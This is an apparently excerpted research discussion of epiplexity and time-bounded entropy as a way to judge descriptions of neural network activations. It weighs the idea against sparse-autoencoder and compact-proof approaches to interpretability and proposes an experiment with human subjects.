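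For example, a good cipher can turn a secret key of 1,000 bits into a million bits that look random. Without a time limit, the output can be described in little more than 1,000 bits, by giving the key and the cipher. An observer without time to search the keys can do no better than treat each bit as a coin toss. For that observer, the time-bounded entropy is close to a million bits and the epiplexity is close to zero.

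If descriptions of a network's activations had to run in less time than GPT-2 takes, the limit would rule out "run GPT-2" directly, whereas Ayonrinde and colleagues had to exclude such codes by requiring each latent to make sense on its own. A time limit would also penalise a short explanation that takes as long to use as the network takes to run, which brings the measure closer to the compact proofs of Gross and colleagues.

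Epiplexity alone doesn't determine which level of description to use. It measures how much structure a given observer can learn from data, not how good an explanation is, so a high value isn't bad. Someone also has to choose the limit $T$, and a different limit can make a different program the best one. If $T$ is large, the best program might be the original network again.

The number of computational steps doesn't measure human effort either. A computer can multiply two large matrices in a moment, while a person may find ten lines of unfamiliar algebra harder than a long list of plain examples. Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity by training neural networks on the data, so in practice the selected program is a neural network that someone would still have to interpret.

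The epiplexity experiments compare datasets to find which are worth training on. Gauderis and colleagues suggest using epiplexity in interpretability but don't test it on explanations. An experiment could rank the same set of SAEs or circuits by description length in bits, with and without a time limit, and test which ranking better predicts how quickly and accurately people answer questions about the network.
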